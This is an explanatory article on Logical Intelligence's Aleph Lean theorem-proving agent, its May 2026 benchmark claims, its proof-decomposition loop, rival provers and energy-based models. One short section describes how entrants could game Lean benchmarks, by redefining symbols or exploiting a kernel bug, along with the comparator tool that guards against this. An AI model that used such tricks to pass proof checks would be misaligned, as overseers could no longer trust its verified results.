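# Aleph, Logical Intelligence's theorem-proving agent, and its May 2026 benchmark results

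## The announcement and the idea of a computer-checked proof

Aleph is an AI agent that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Logical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, develops it. In May 2026 the company announced that Aleph had the top score on four public tests. PutnamBench and lean-eval (which the company spells "LeanEval") consist of theorems from mathematics. VeriSoftBench and Verina are about whether software is correct.

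Logical Intelligence announced the results in two blog posts and a press release. The first post, *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026), appeared on 14 May and gave the scores in the table below. The second, *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026), followed on 20 May. It repeated three of the scores, changed the one for lean-eval and added a fifth benchmark, MathArena, whose 41 theorems come from research papers. The press release (Logical Intelligence, 2026) went out on 21 May and covered only the original four benchmarks.

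| Test | Content | Aleph | Rivals the company named |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 672 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition | 668 of 672 (99.4%) | Seed-Prover 1.5 (ByteDance) 86%; Hilbert (Apple) 69% |
| lean-eval | Hard theorems chosen by the Lean developers | 31 of 60 | Aristotle (Harmonic) 27 of 60; Claude Opus 4.7, with human guidance, 19 of 60 |
| VeriSoftBench | 100 tasks from real software verification | 94% | Aristotle 69%; Gemini 3 Pro (Google) 65% |
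| Verina | Short programs and statements of what they must do | 100% | Aristotle 96.8% |

Three of the four rows come from leaderboards that outsiders run. Verina has no leaderboard, but the company reports that Verina's creators confirmed the score. The lean-eval score was the least settled. The company gave it as 31 of 60 and, six days later, as 27 of 55, with ByteDance one problem behind. The press release includes no lean-eval score. By 1 June, ByteDance's Seed Prover had moved into first place on the Lean developers' leaderboard, with 45 problems solved.

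All three texts also say that provers were solving less than 2% of PutnamBench "last summer". That baseline is doubtful. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists one system with 331 problems solved and another, Hilbert, with 462 by late September 2025. The company's own comparison includes the same Hilbert result, as 69%. Progress was fast, but much of it came before Aleph.

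The company's interest in these tests has more to do with software than with mathematics. Its business is formal verification, proving mathematically that a program or a design meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. In its press release, the company presents the four scores as evidence that formally verified code generation is now "a practical reality" for software that runs critical infrastructure. How far the scores support this claim depends on what a checked proof establishes.

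Eve Bodnia founded Logical Intelligence and is its chief executive. A January 2026 company release lists Michael Freedman, who won the Fields Medal for work in topology, as chief of mathematics, and Vlad Isenbaev, a former Facebook engineer and winner of the ICPC programming contest, as chief of AI. Alex Fetisov is chief technology officer. Patrick Hillmann, formerly of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is listed as chief strategy officer in the January release and chief operating officer in the May release. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, became founding chair of the company's Technical Research Board in January, as Padmanabhan (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board*. LeCun's own startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence, is a separate firm that raised $1.03 billion in March, according to Bloomberg's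 *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Logical Intelligence describes itself as a pioneer of energy-based reasoning models, a different kind of AI from the language models behind ChatGPT. Its own energy-based model is called Kona.

### A theorem and its proof in Lean

Mathematicians normally state a theorem in English mixed with symbols, and other mathematicians read the proof and decide whether they believe it. In Lean, the theorem and the proof are both code. The theorem's code is called the formal statement, and every symbol in it has an exact definition. The proof's code has to derive that statement from those definitions and from theorems that Lean has already checked.

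A small example is Problem B1 of the 1988 William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, the yearly contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada that PutnamBench draws its problems from. According to the *PutnamBench* website, the problem is among the easiest the competition has ever set. A positive integer is composite if it is a product *ab* of two integers that are each at least 2. The task is to prove that every composite number equals *xy* + *xz* + *yz* + 1 for some positive integers *x*, *y* and *z*.

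The problem has three unknowns and only one equation, and a solver can pick any values that work. Setting *z* = 1 turns the expression into *xy* + *x* + *y* + 1, which factors as (*x* + 1)(*y* + 1). This product must equal *ab*, so *x* = *a* − 1 and *y* = *b* − 1 work. Both are at least 1, as the problem requires, because *a* and *b* are at least 2. For 15 = 3 × 5, this gives *x* = 2, *y* = 4 and *z* = 1, and 8 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 15.

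The Lean version follows the same steps. Lean ignores the rest of a line after a double dash, so the comments on the right are only for human readers.

```
theorem putnam_1988_b1 :
  ∀ a ≥ 2, ∀ b ≥ 2,          -- for any integers a and b of at least 2
  ∃ x y z : ℤ,               -- some integers x, y, z exist
  x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0 ∧    -- all of them positive
  a * b = x * y + x * z + y * z + 1   -- that satisfy the equation
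:= by                        -- the statement ends, the proof begins
  intro a ha b hb            -- take any such a and b
  use a - 1, b - 1, 1        -- the values for x, y and z
  constructor                -- split off the first claim
  linarith                   -- a - 1 is positive
  constructor                -- split off the next one
  linarith                   -- b - 1 is positive
  constructor                -- and the next
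  linarith                   -- 1 is positive
  ring                       -- the two sides of the equation agree
```

Only the line that begins with `use` requires an idea. Once it supplies the three values, four routine claims remain, which are proved with commands called tactics. `linarith` handles simple inequalities, such as the step from *a* ≥ 2 to *a* − 1 > 0. `ring` multiplies out both sides of an equation and compares them. Here, (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) + (*a* − 1) + (*b* − 1) + 1 simplifies to *ab*. If the `use` line had supplied *a*, *b* and 1 instead, the right-hand side would have been *ab* + *a* + *b* + 1. `ring` would then have failed, and Lean would have reported an error along with the claim it could not prove.

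The language model GPT-4 wrote this proof. When Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *PutnamBench*, they gave GPT-4 ten attempts at each of the 640 Lean problems it contained at the time. GPT-4 solved this problem on its first attempt and solved none of the others.

### The kernel and Mathlib

A tactic like `linarith` is a fairly complicated program, and complicated programs have bugs. A bug in a tactic can stop a good proof from going through, but it cannot by itself make a false theorem pass. Every tactic has to output a complete low-level proof in Lean's core language, and a small separate program, the kernel, checks that proof against the rules of logic. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else. The guide *What is the kernel?* explains that the kernel is kept small and separate so that users have to trust only a modest amount of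 code, rather than all of Lean and every tactic written for it.

The kernel is still software, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed one that let a deliberately malicious program get a supposed proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. To guard against such bugs, they have several independently written kernels check the same proof.

The 1988 problem needs only integers and arithmetic, but few theorems are so self-contained. A problem about continuous functions or finite groups needs definitions of those things, and is easier to prove with the standard theorems about them. Both the definitions and the theorems come from Mathlib, the large shared library of mathematics already proved in Lean. It is hard to test provers on mathematics that Mathlib lacks. Tsoukalas and colleagues could formally state only a few of the Putnam's geometry and probability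 problems, because the libraries had too little on those subjects. Lean-eval's developers ask for problems that can be stated mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup.

The gaps are wider for research mathematics. In December 2025, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said in a forum thread opened by Zheng (2025), *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*, that he thought it had just about become possible to state the main result of a thirty-year-old PhD thesis using Mathlib alone, but that it would be a long way yet before the main intermediate results in its proof could be stated.

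### Grading without a grader

At the Putnam itself, people read the solutions and mark each of the twelve problems out of ten. An incomplete argument can earn some points, though usually not many, since the median total is typically zero out of 120. Many AI mathematics benchmarks compare only the final answer with a key, so a model can get full marks for a correct answer even if its reasoning is bad.

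A Lean benchmark checks the whole argument without anyone having to read it. The organisers publish the formal statement with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The entrant replaces the placeholder with a proof, and Lean accepts or rejects the result. Logical Intelligence accurately emphasises that there is "no partial credit". If a proof rests on twenty lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove the main one) and only nineteen are complete, the main theorem is unproved and the score is zero. Leaving a `sorry` in the twentieth doesn't help, because Lean can list every unproved assumption a theorem depends on, including the placeholder.

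Entrants could try to cheat in subtler ways, for instance by redefining a symbol so that the statement looks the same but is easier to prove. The Lean reference manual groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends a tool called comparator for both. Comparator checks that the submitted statement, including every definition it uses, exactly matches the organisers' version. It also checks that the proof passes the kernel, or several kernels if the user asks for them, and assumes only permitted axioms. The lean-eval leaderboard uses this tool.

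Lean automatically rejects wrong proofs, so an entrant can try again without losing points, though each attempt takes time and money. Tsoukalas and colleagues allow for these retries by counting a problem as solved if any one of a set number of attempts succeeds. A score of 668 out of 672 therefore means that Aleph eventually found a valid proof for 668 problems, not that 99.4% of the proofs it proposed were valid. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) documents a later run in which Aleph called Lean's checker an average of 2,538 times per problem.

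### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but according to the Lean manual, it cannot determine whether that statement means what its author intended. The 1988 problem shows that even a small mistake in the formal statement can change its meaning.

Suppose the person who typed the statement had written `≥ 0` in place of `> 0` for *x*, *y* and *z*. Then *x* = *ab* − 1, *y* = 1 and *z* = 0 satisfy the equation, since (*ab* − 1) + 0 + 0 + 1 = *ab*. The theorem is true, so the kernel would accept the proof. But the same approach works for every positive integer, including primes, so the theorem no longer depends on the number being composite, and the proof no longer needs the clever step. A prover would get full credit without solving the intended problem.

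A slip elsewhere can instead make the statement false, and so impossible to prove. If the statement allowed *a* and *b* to be 1, it would claim that 1 can be written as *xy* + *xz* + *yz* + 1 with all three numbers positive, but that expression is never less than 4. A prover that keeps failing may eventually find this counterexample. The assumptions can also contradict each other by accident, and the proof is then worthless because any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions.

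Such errors are common even in careful work. Seven students with experience in formal proof wrote the original PutnamBench statements by hand, spending about 25 minutes on each, and a second person checked every one. Even so, by August 2026 Aleph had found errors in 28 of the 672 Lean statements, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. The software benchmarks also contain errors. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the company's prover showed 23 of Verina's 189 formal specifications to be false.

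These counts probably overrepresent the less harmful kind of mistake, because a false statement blocks the prover and gets noticed, while a statement accidentally made too easy gets a valid proof and leaves people little reason to check it again. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files accompanying OpenAI's mathematics papers in October 2026 did not state the theorem the paper claimed. Logical Intelligence acknowledges the problem in its account of the PutnamBench result, noting in parentheses that someone has to make sure the Lean translation encodes the intended constraints.

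### Coding agent or theorem prover

Lean checks proofs automatically, so a program can use the result as well as a person can. A large language model (LLM), which produces text one token at a time, often makes a mistake in its first attempt to prove a hard theorem. An agent is a program that calls models and tools repeatedly and uses each result to decide the next step. An agent for theorem proving can pass Lean's error message back to the model, ask for a repair, or try another approach. Aleph is such an agent. It called OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the PutnamBench result that Logical Intelligence announced in May.

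The company uses several names and descriptions for Aleph. The press release calls it an "AI coding agent". The post from the day before calls it "Aleph Prover", a system for constructing formal proofs, and the technical page from August calls it "Formal Theorem Prover". A more recent product page, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph*, describes an "agentic reasoning and orchestration system" with uses including scientific discovery. Some of this variation is marketing, and some reflects changes in the product. In *Aleph Prover by Logical Intelligence*, a Lean forum thread that Jiang (2025) started, Bodnia wrote in December 2025 that Aleph had started as an internal tool for comparing the company's model with others and that nobody had planned to sell it.

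"Theorem prover" describes Aleph's work in the May benchmarks better than "coding agent" does. In both PutnamBench and lean-eval, Aleph starts with a formal statement that someone else has fixed and has to find a proof the kernel will accept, rather than write a program.

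## How Aleph builds a proof

A user gives Aleph a theorem, a time budget and a cost budget. The theorem can be a formal statement in Lean, a link to a GitHub repository or a sentence in English. A theorem in English must be translated into Lean before proving can start. Aleph then works until it finds a proof or uses up the budget.

Logical Intelligence outlined the process in its post about the 668 PutnamBench solutions. Aleph uses language models to plan, prove and refine. It plans by splitting the theorem into lemmas, then generates candidate proofs of those lemmas, and Lean's kernel checks each one. It then refines the plan based on which lemmas have been proved. The company calls the process recursive, so Aleph can presumably split a hard lemma the same way it splits the original theorem.

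```
prove(theorem, time budget, cost budget):
    plan = a model splits the theorem into lemmas
    while time and money remain:
        for every lemma that still lacks a proof, in parallel:
            a model writes a candidate proof in Lean
            if Lean accepts the proof, keep it
        if every lemma has a proof and the theorem follows from them:
            return the complete Lean proof
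        plan = a model revises the plan, given which lemmas
               have proofs and which do not
               (a hard lemma can go through "prove" itself)
    return "no proof found"
```

The company's description is only a few sentences long, so this outline fills in some details, such as the order of the checks.

### A lemma from a cryptography paper

An early post by Logical Intelligence describes a theorem that Aleph could not prove as stated, Lemma 4.3 from a paper on Ligero. Ligero is a cryptographic method for proving that a computer did a long calculation correctly, so that nobody else has to repeat it. Blockchain developers use such methods to move work off the chain and save on fees. The team gave Aleph the lemma already stated in Lean.

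The lemma involves a whole number *e* and a finite field *F*, which is a number system with finitely many elements where the usual arithmetic works. At one point the proof has to pick an element α of *F* that avoids certain bad values. According to the paper, at most 2*e* values are bad, so any other value will do. But *F* needs at least 2*e* + 1 elements to guarantee that another value exists, and the lemma as printed required only *e*.

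If *e* = 3, up to six values can be bad. A field with five elements meets the printed condition, but all five could be bad. A field with seven elements always has at least one good value.

A simple plan for the proof would have three lemmas:

1. At most 2*e* elements of *F* are bad.
2. Some element of *F* is not bad.
3. Any element that is not bad gives the conclusion.

This plan follows the paper's argument. Aleph's own plan was surely more detailed, since the finished proofs run to almost 4,000 lines.

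In the first round, models write proofs of all three lemmas and Lean checks them. Suppose the proofs of lemmas 1 and 3 pass, and Aleph keeps them. The proofs of lemma 2 keep failing, because lemma 1 doesn't rule out that every element is bad in a field with 2*e* elements or fewer. Rewriting the proof of lemma 2 doesn't help, so the next revision has to find a different argument or change the theorem.

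Aleph suggested changing the theorem. It reported that the lemma was difficult to prove under the printed condition and would be much easier if *F* had at least 2*e* + 1 elements. Aleph proved it after this correction. According to the company, the solution took a few hours and nobody on the team wrote any Lean code. In the three-lemma plan, only lemma 2 would need a new proof after the correction, as long as the other two proofs don't use the size of *F*.

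The company does not report a counterexample to the printed lemma, so it may still be true for smaller fields, though it would need a different proof. The corrected lemma is weaker because it covers fewer fields. Lean cannot determine whether the weaker version is enough for the cryptography that relies on it, so someone has to decide.

### Why splitting helps

Aleph's PutnamBench proofs contain about 18 lemmas and theorems on average, according to Logical Intelligence's August report. Suppose a model has an even chance of proving each of 18 lemmas on each attempt. If it writes the whole proof at once, it gets all 18 right about once in 262,000 attempts. If Lean checks the lemmas separately and Aleph keeps the ones that pass, each lemma takes two attempts on average, or 36 in total. Aleph would need five or six rounds if it worked on all the lemmas in parallel.

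In practice, some lemmas are harder than others, and a single hard one can hold up the whole proof. Even then, the model only has to repair that lemma. The average proof in the August report is 924 lines long, or roughly 50 lines per lemma, so the model works from a short piece of code and an error message about that piece.

Harder problems seem to need more lemmas. Aleph's first 500 PutnamBench solutions averaged 15 lemmas each. The 31 that Logical Intelligence added in January 2026, on problems that two cheaper runs had failed to solve, averaged 33. Harder theorems tend to have longer proofs anyway, so this doesn't show that splitting caused the success. Running Aleph with splitting switched off would be a better test, but the company has published no such experiment.

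Two other groups have run experiments of this kind on their own agents. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Apple and UC San Diego that splits theorems recursively. The researchers tested it on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems in Lean. On its own, the agent's proving model, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved about 75% of them with four attempts at each. When the agent could split problems up to two levels deep, it solved 98.4%.

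Part of that gain comes from extra computation, because splitting takes many more calls to the models. But more attempts alone don't produce the whole gain. Goedel-Prover-V2 reached 92.2% with 8,192 attempts per problem, against 99.2% for the full Hilbert system. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general-purpose model that does Hilbert's planning, reached only 49.1% when it wrote whole proofs by itself, even with 16,384 attempts.

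The second experiment tests the value of keeping proved lemmas. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent from Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, that stores lemmas in a shared graph. If two plans need the same lemma, LEAP proves it once. The graph can also hold lemmas that no current plan needs but that may be useful later. Kung and colleagues tested LEAP with and without this sharing on olympiad-style problems. Sharing raised the number solved from 22 to 25 on a set of 30 easier problems, and from 12 to 17 on a set of 30 harder ones. The sets are small, but the gain is larger on the harder problems, where a search has more finished work to lose.

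### Where the loop breaks

A plan may include a false lemma. Every attempt to prove it will fail, but each rejection from Lean shows only that one attempt was wrong. An agent that keeps trying can use up its whole budget on that lemma.

Hilbert first gives the proving model four quick attempts at the lemma, since these take little compute and a valid proof shows that the lemma is true. If all four fail, the general-purpose model judges whether the lemma is true and correctly stated. If it judges that it isn't, Hilbert rewrites the plan. Varambally and colleagues found that common faults were missing conditions and errors caused by quirks of Lean's number types. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 comes out as 0, and a lemma that looks true on paper can be false in Lean.

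The model's verdict can also be wrong. A counterexample is stronger evidence, and Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph produced counterexamples to 15 of PutnamBench's formal statements. The company does not explain what makes Aleph switch from trying to prove a statement to trying to refute it. On PutnamBench, Aleph could also compare each Lean statement with the official English version, and people checked every correction it proposed. It would not always have this help elsewhere.

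A plan can fail even if all its lemmas are true, because the theorem may not follow from them. In the Ligero example, a plan with lemmas 1 and 3 but not lemma 2 has this gap. Hilbert and LEAP look for such gaps before they prove any of the lemmas. They write the main proof as if the lemmas were already available, with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof, and have Lean check the result. If Lean accepts it, proving the lemmas will complete the theorem. Logical Intelligence has not disclosed whether Aleph does this. Lean's final check would catch the gap in any case, but possibly after Aleph had proved lemmas it couldn't use.

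A plan can pass this check and still be useless. A theorem follows from itself, so a plan whose only lemma repeats the theorem would pass. Kung and colleagues saw a version of this on Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam. The agent expanded the definitions in its goal to get a first lemma, then folded them back up to get a second, which was word for word the original goal under a new name. It repeated this cycle until its budget ran out. LEAP normally has a language model review each plan and reject those that don't make the problem easier. LEAP needed two runs to prove A5 with this reviewer and failed in all eight runs without it. This was only one problem, chosen because it was among the hardest, so it is weak evidence of how often the reviewer matters.

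The third kind of trouble is missing library material. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes the company's attempt to formalize the argument in Lean. The version of Aleph then in use failed. A newer one succeeded with a 33,087-line proof, but the argument relies on number theory theorems that Mathlib lacks. The work began by assuming around 30 of these without proof and ended with only two still assumed, both from the 1960s. Aleph found on its own that a public Lean project on the prime number theorem already contained some of the missing results, and suggested reusing them.

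Assuming a theorem without proof again raises the risk that its formal statement is wrong. After Aleph's first run, Kevin Buzzard found errors in the Lean versions of the assumed theorems, and Aleph corrected them in a second run. Logical Intelligence warns against reading the result as evidence of fully autonomous mathematical reasoning. Entrants cannot add assumptions on a benchmark, so Aleph would have had to prove the two remaining theorems as well.

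### What the company has disclosed

The company has disclosed the three tasks and the inputs, and has said that many Lean checks run in parallel. It says it paired Aleph with GPT-5.2 on PutnamBench. It also publishes statistics for its runs and some finished proofs. One of these proofs, listed in Lean's public package directory, Reservoir, as *Central Binomial Tail Bounds (Conjecture 6.3)*, settles a conjecture that Matus Telgarsky made in 2009 about the binomial distribution. A finished proof shows which lemmas Aleph ended up using, but not which plans it abandoned or how it chose between plans.

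Much of what an engineer would need to rebuild Aleph is unpublished. Logical Intelligence has not released the prompts or the search rules that determine how many attempts a lemma gets, when Aleph splits a lemma again, when it gives up on a plan, and how it divides the budget among the pieces. It is also unclear which models do which tasks. On a recent product page, the company refers to "different models, reasoning architectures, verification tools" but names none of them.

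Logical Intelligence writes in its PutnamBench reports that Aleph "has been fine-tuned specifically for proving properties of code". This is hard to interpret because fine-tuning normally means training an existing model further on examples of a particular kind of work, whereas Aleph is an agent, and the sentence names no model or training data. The company used the sentence in its November 2025 report on the first 500 solutions, and it was still there in August 2026.

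"Fine-tuned" could mean at least two things here. Aleph may include a smaller model that Logical Intelligence trained on proofs about code, alongside a general-purpose one such as GPT-5.2. Or the company may be using the term loosely to mean that engineers adjusted the prompts and tools with code in mind. There is some support for the first reading in an older product page, *AI formal verification*, where the company credits an "in-house AI model" with automating up to 90% of the work, under human oversight. But it doesn't say there whether that model is part of Aleph. In its post of 20 May 2026, the company also says that models like ChatGPT helped with "various research and training tasks", but not what it was training.

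In the forum thread that Jiang started in December 2025, Lean users asked how Aleph worked. They could find only the company's remarks about energy-based models, and some guessed that it was related to the diffusion models that generate images. No one from the company replied in the archived thread. One user did find a company release that described Aleph as an internal tool built on top of an LLM. Another company release cites an "Aleph white paper", but the link goes to the PutnamBench results page.

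On 14 May 2026 Logical Intelligence promised more technical information in a separate post from Alex Fetisov, its chief technology officer. There is no sign that it has appeared. The company's account of the Erdős result two weeks later describes what the new version of Aleph did and how people checked the result, but not how the new version differs from the old one.

### Hilbert, Seed-Prover, Aristotle and LEAP

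Aleph's main rivals also plan in ordinary mathematical language and write proofs in Lean, but they differ in which models write the Lean code. Some teams train a specialized model on large numbers of formal proofs, while others use a general-purpose language model.

| System | Planning | Writing Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph | Language models; GPT-5.2 on PutnamBench | Language models; any specially trained part undisclosed |
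| Hilbert | General-purpose model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Specially trained prover, with the general-purpose model as a backup |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | General-purpose model | Specially trained prover |
| Aristotle | General-purpose model | Specially trained prover |
| LEAP | General-purpose model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | The same general-purpose model |

Hilbert is the easiest to compare with Aleph, because its designers published the whole procedure. The specially trained prover first makes four attempts at the full theorem. If they fail, Gemini searches Mathlib for useful theorems, writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a Lean outline with gaps. The prover then tries to prove the lemma at each gap. If it fails and the lemma still looks true, Gemini writes a short proof itself. Hilbert abandons any incorrect attempt longer than 30 lines, because that length suggests the lemma needs splitting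 again. The splitting can go five levels deep. On miniF2F problems that needed splitting, the Mathlib search cut the average number of calls to Gemini from 862 to 548.

Less is public about ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle. Varambally and colleagues class the original Seed-Prover as a prover model, meaning one trained for formal proofs. Kung and colleagues group version 1.5, the one in Logical Intelligence's comparison, with Hilbert and Aristotle as systems in which general-purpose models do the informal reasoning and specialised ones handle the Lean steps. In the talk abstract *Aristotle, an AI theorem prover using Lean*, Harmonic's Alex Best (2026) confirms that Aristotle was trained by reinforcement learning on Lean proofs, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Aristotle searches in smaller steps than Hilbert. It explores many possible next tactics in a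 partial proof, and a trained model estimates which branches are worth continuing. A separate part of the system proposes lemmas, and another handles geometry.

LEAP has no specially trained prover. Its results suggest that general-purpose models are well suited to a loop like Aleph's because they can use error messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 of the 30 easier olympiad-style problems with 128 independent attempts at each, and 11 with a single attempt and up to 20 rounds of revision using Lean's feedback. The specially trained Goedel-Prover-V2 went from 3 to 2 in the same comparison.

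Kung and colleagues also tested several systems on the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved none when they wrote whole proofs, even with 128 attempts per problem. Hilbert solved 4, Aristotle 9 and LEAP all 12, with two runs each. Special training is therefore no longer necessary for a top result on problems of this kind, but it may still help. Kung and colleagues leave open the possibility that a combined system would do better.

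Going by its public description, Aleph resembles LEAP if GPT-5.2 wrote all its PutnamBench proofs, and Hilbert if "fine-tuned" refers to a separate prover. Either way, the choice of general-purpose model probably matters a great deal. Hilbert solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker open model gpt-oss-120b and kept the same prover, Hilbert solved 88, about as many as the prover solves alone.

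But the loop matters too, since Hilbert and LEAP both used Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Putnam 2025 test and LEAP solved three times as many problems. Logical Intelligence designed Aleph to work with different models, so it could test Aleph with a weaker model and GPT-5.2 in a simpler loop. It has published neither comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of Aleph's PutnamBench score comes from GPT-5.2 and how much from Aleph itself.

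## Energy-based models and whether Aleph uses one

GPT-5.2 is a language model, but Logical Intelligence is better known for its work on energy-based models. An energy-based model gives every candidate answer a number, called its energy, and looks for the answer with the lowest energy. The company's descriptions of Aleph suggest that it uses ordinary language models. However, several company announcements discuss Kona, Logical Intelligence's energy-based model, alongside Aleph's benchmark scores, and some readers have concluded that an energy-based model produced those scores.

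### Finding an answer by lowering a number

An energy function E(*x*, *y*) takes a problem *x* and a candidate answer *y* and returns a single number, which is low if the answer fits the problem and high if it doesn't. Inference, the process of getting an answer from the model, means keeping *x* fixed and searching for the *y* that minimises E(*x*, *y*).

Suppose the problem is to find two numbers *a* and *b* such that *a* + *b* = 5 and *a* − 2*b* = −1. A candidate answer is a pair (*a*, *b*). One possible energy measures how far the pair misses each equation, squares the two misses and adds them:

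E = (*a* + *b* − 5)² + (*a* − 2*b* + 1)²

Squares are never negative, so the energy is zero only if both equations hold. At the starting guess (0, 0), the energy is 25 + 1 = 26.

Gradient descent improves the guess by working out how steeply the energy changes with each number, then moving downhill. The two slopes are

∂E/∂*a* = 2(*a* + *b* − 5) + 2(*a* − 2*b* + 1)

∂E/∂*b* = 2(*a* + *b* − 5) − 4(*a* − 2*b* + 1)

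At (0, 0) the slopes are −8 and −14, so increasing either number lowers the energy, and increasing *b* lowers it faster. A step of size 0.1 subtracts a tenth of its slope from each number, which gives (0.8, 1.4).

| Step | *a* | *b* | Miss on first equation | Miss on second equation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | −5 | 1 | 26 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −2.8 | −1 | 8.84 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.56 | −1.88 | −0.56 | 3.85 |
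| 3 | 2.05 | 1.71 | −1.24 | −0.38 | 1.68 |
| Minimum | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each step after the first cuts the energy by a little more than half, and the guesses close in on (3, 2).

Gradient descent is unnecessary for solving two simple equations, but it becomes useful when a problem has thousands of unknowns or when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In the second case, a neural network can compute the energy, and training adjusts the network until correct answers get lower energies than wrong ones.

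In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) built a small model of this kind. Its energy function scores an internal state, a list of numbers that represents a partly worked-out answer. The model refines the state by gradient descent and stops when the energy's slope is nearly zero. If it has several candidates, it keeps the one with the lowest energy. The model has 1.8 million parameters and solved 99.9% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard Sudoku puzzles.

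A learned energy is only an estimate, however. Suppose training produced a slightly wrong version of the example, with (*a* − 2*b* + 1.3)² as its second term. The minimum would move to (2.9, 2.1), where the energy is zero but *a* − 2*b* is −1.3 instead of the required −1. The mistake doesn't show in the energy, and the only way to find it is to put the numbers back into the original equations.

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid. A low energy might help an agent decide which proof to try next, but it does not make the proof valid.

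The search can also fail when the energy function is good. The example has a single valley, so every downhill path ends at the same point. A harder problem may have many valleys, and gradient descent can settle at the bottom of a shallow one. Chen and colleagues added exploration to their training partly to find more of these low points.

### How different are language models?

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. Given the same two equations, it might write *a* = 2 and then, with that value already in the text, write *b* = 3, which satisfies the first equation but not the second.

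In Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), Bodnia and Boris Hanin, a Princeton professor who advises the company, make three criticisms of reasoning this way. Changing an early step usually means regenerating a long stretch of text. Standard training rewards predicting the next token, not getting a whole chain of reasoning right. And tokens are discrete, so an argument can't be nudged in the right direction the way gradient descent nudged *a* from 0 to 0.8.

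The first criticism is weaker than it looks, because an LLM can write that *a* = 2 fails and then try *a* = 3. In Jiang's Lean forum thread about Aleph, Kelly Davis pointed out that current LLMs can look back at their earlier text while thinking, which lets them return to the middle of a proof. Davis did not claim to know which approach would be better. Aleph can also redo one lemma and keep the rest.

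Jiang made a similar point about speed. An energy-based model can work on all parts of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right, but several ordinary LLMs can also work in parallel if someone splits a theorem into subgoals. Aleph already splits theorems into lemmas.

Bodnia and Hanin emphasize feedback most. If a system learns only at the end that its plan has failed, it has to guess what went wrong. An energy function that also scores unfinished plans could show which part is broken. Their criticism is fair for an LLM working alone, but Aleph's models also get feedback from Lean on each lemma.

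Lean cannot rate a plan before Aleph has tried to prove its lemmas. A learned score that flagged bad plans early could save Aleph a lot of work, even if it were sometimes wrong. Scoring plans this way is probably the most promising use of an energy-based model in Aleph.

Another participant in the forum thread questioned whether the two kinds of model are so distinct, since even LLMs can be viewed as energy-based. An LLM gives each token a probability, and the probability of a whole text is the product of those numbers. If the text's energy is defined as the negative logarithm of that product, the most probable text has the lowest energy. For example, a text whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and an energy of about 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02.

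So an LLM can have an energy too, and the important differences are in what the energy measures and how the model searches. An LLM normally samples tokens from left to right and does not search for the text with the lowest total energy. Its low energy means only that the text is a likely continuation, and a likely proof can be wrong. Training a score on whole chains of reasoning could still be an improvement, but results would have to show that.

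### Kona

Kona works on a reasoning trace, Logical Intelligence's term for the intermediate steps toward an answer, such as subgoals, calculations or the outline of a proof. According to the company, Kona generates the complete trace at once, as vectors (lists of numbers) rather than words. A learned energy function scores all or part of the trace, and Kona then uses approximate gradients to edit the parts that seem to be causing problems.

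Sudoku illustrates what editing in a continuous space could mean. Each cell in a finished puzzle contains one digit, but during the search a model could treat a cell as 70% a 4 and 30% a 7, then shift those weights as the rest of the grid changes. Kona's vectors may be much harder to interpret, but they allow the same kind of small adjustment.

Kona can also take the desired conclusion as an input. That could suit proofs, where the assumptions and the conclusion are both fixed and the prover has to find the steps between them. In the forum thread, Nikolas Kuhn gave the same reason for expecting diffusion models, which refine a whole output over many steps, to do well at proofs.

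A finished Lean proof has to be exact text, however, and no tactic lies halfway between `ring` and `linarith`, so something must turn Kona's vectors into code that Lean accepts. Bodnia and Hanin have LLMs translate to and from natural language, but they do not explain how a trace would become a Lean proof.

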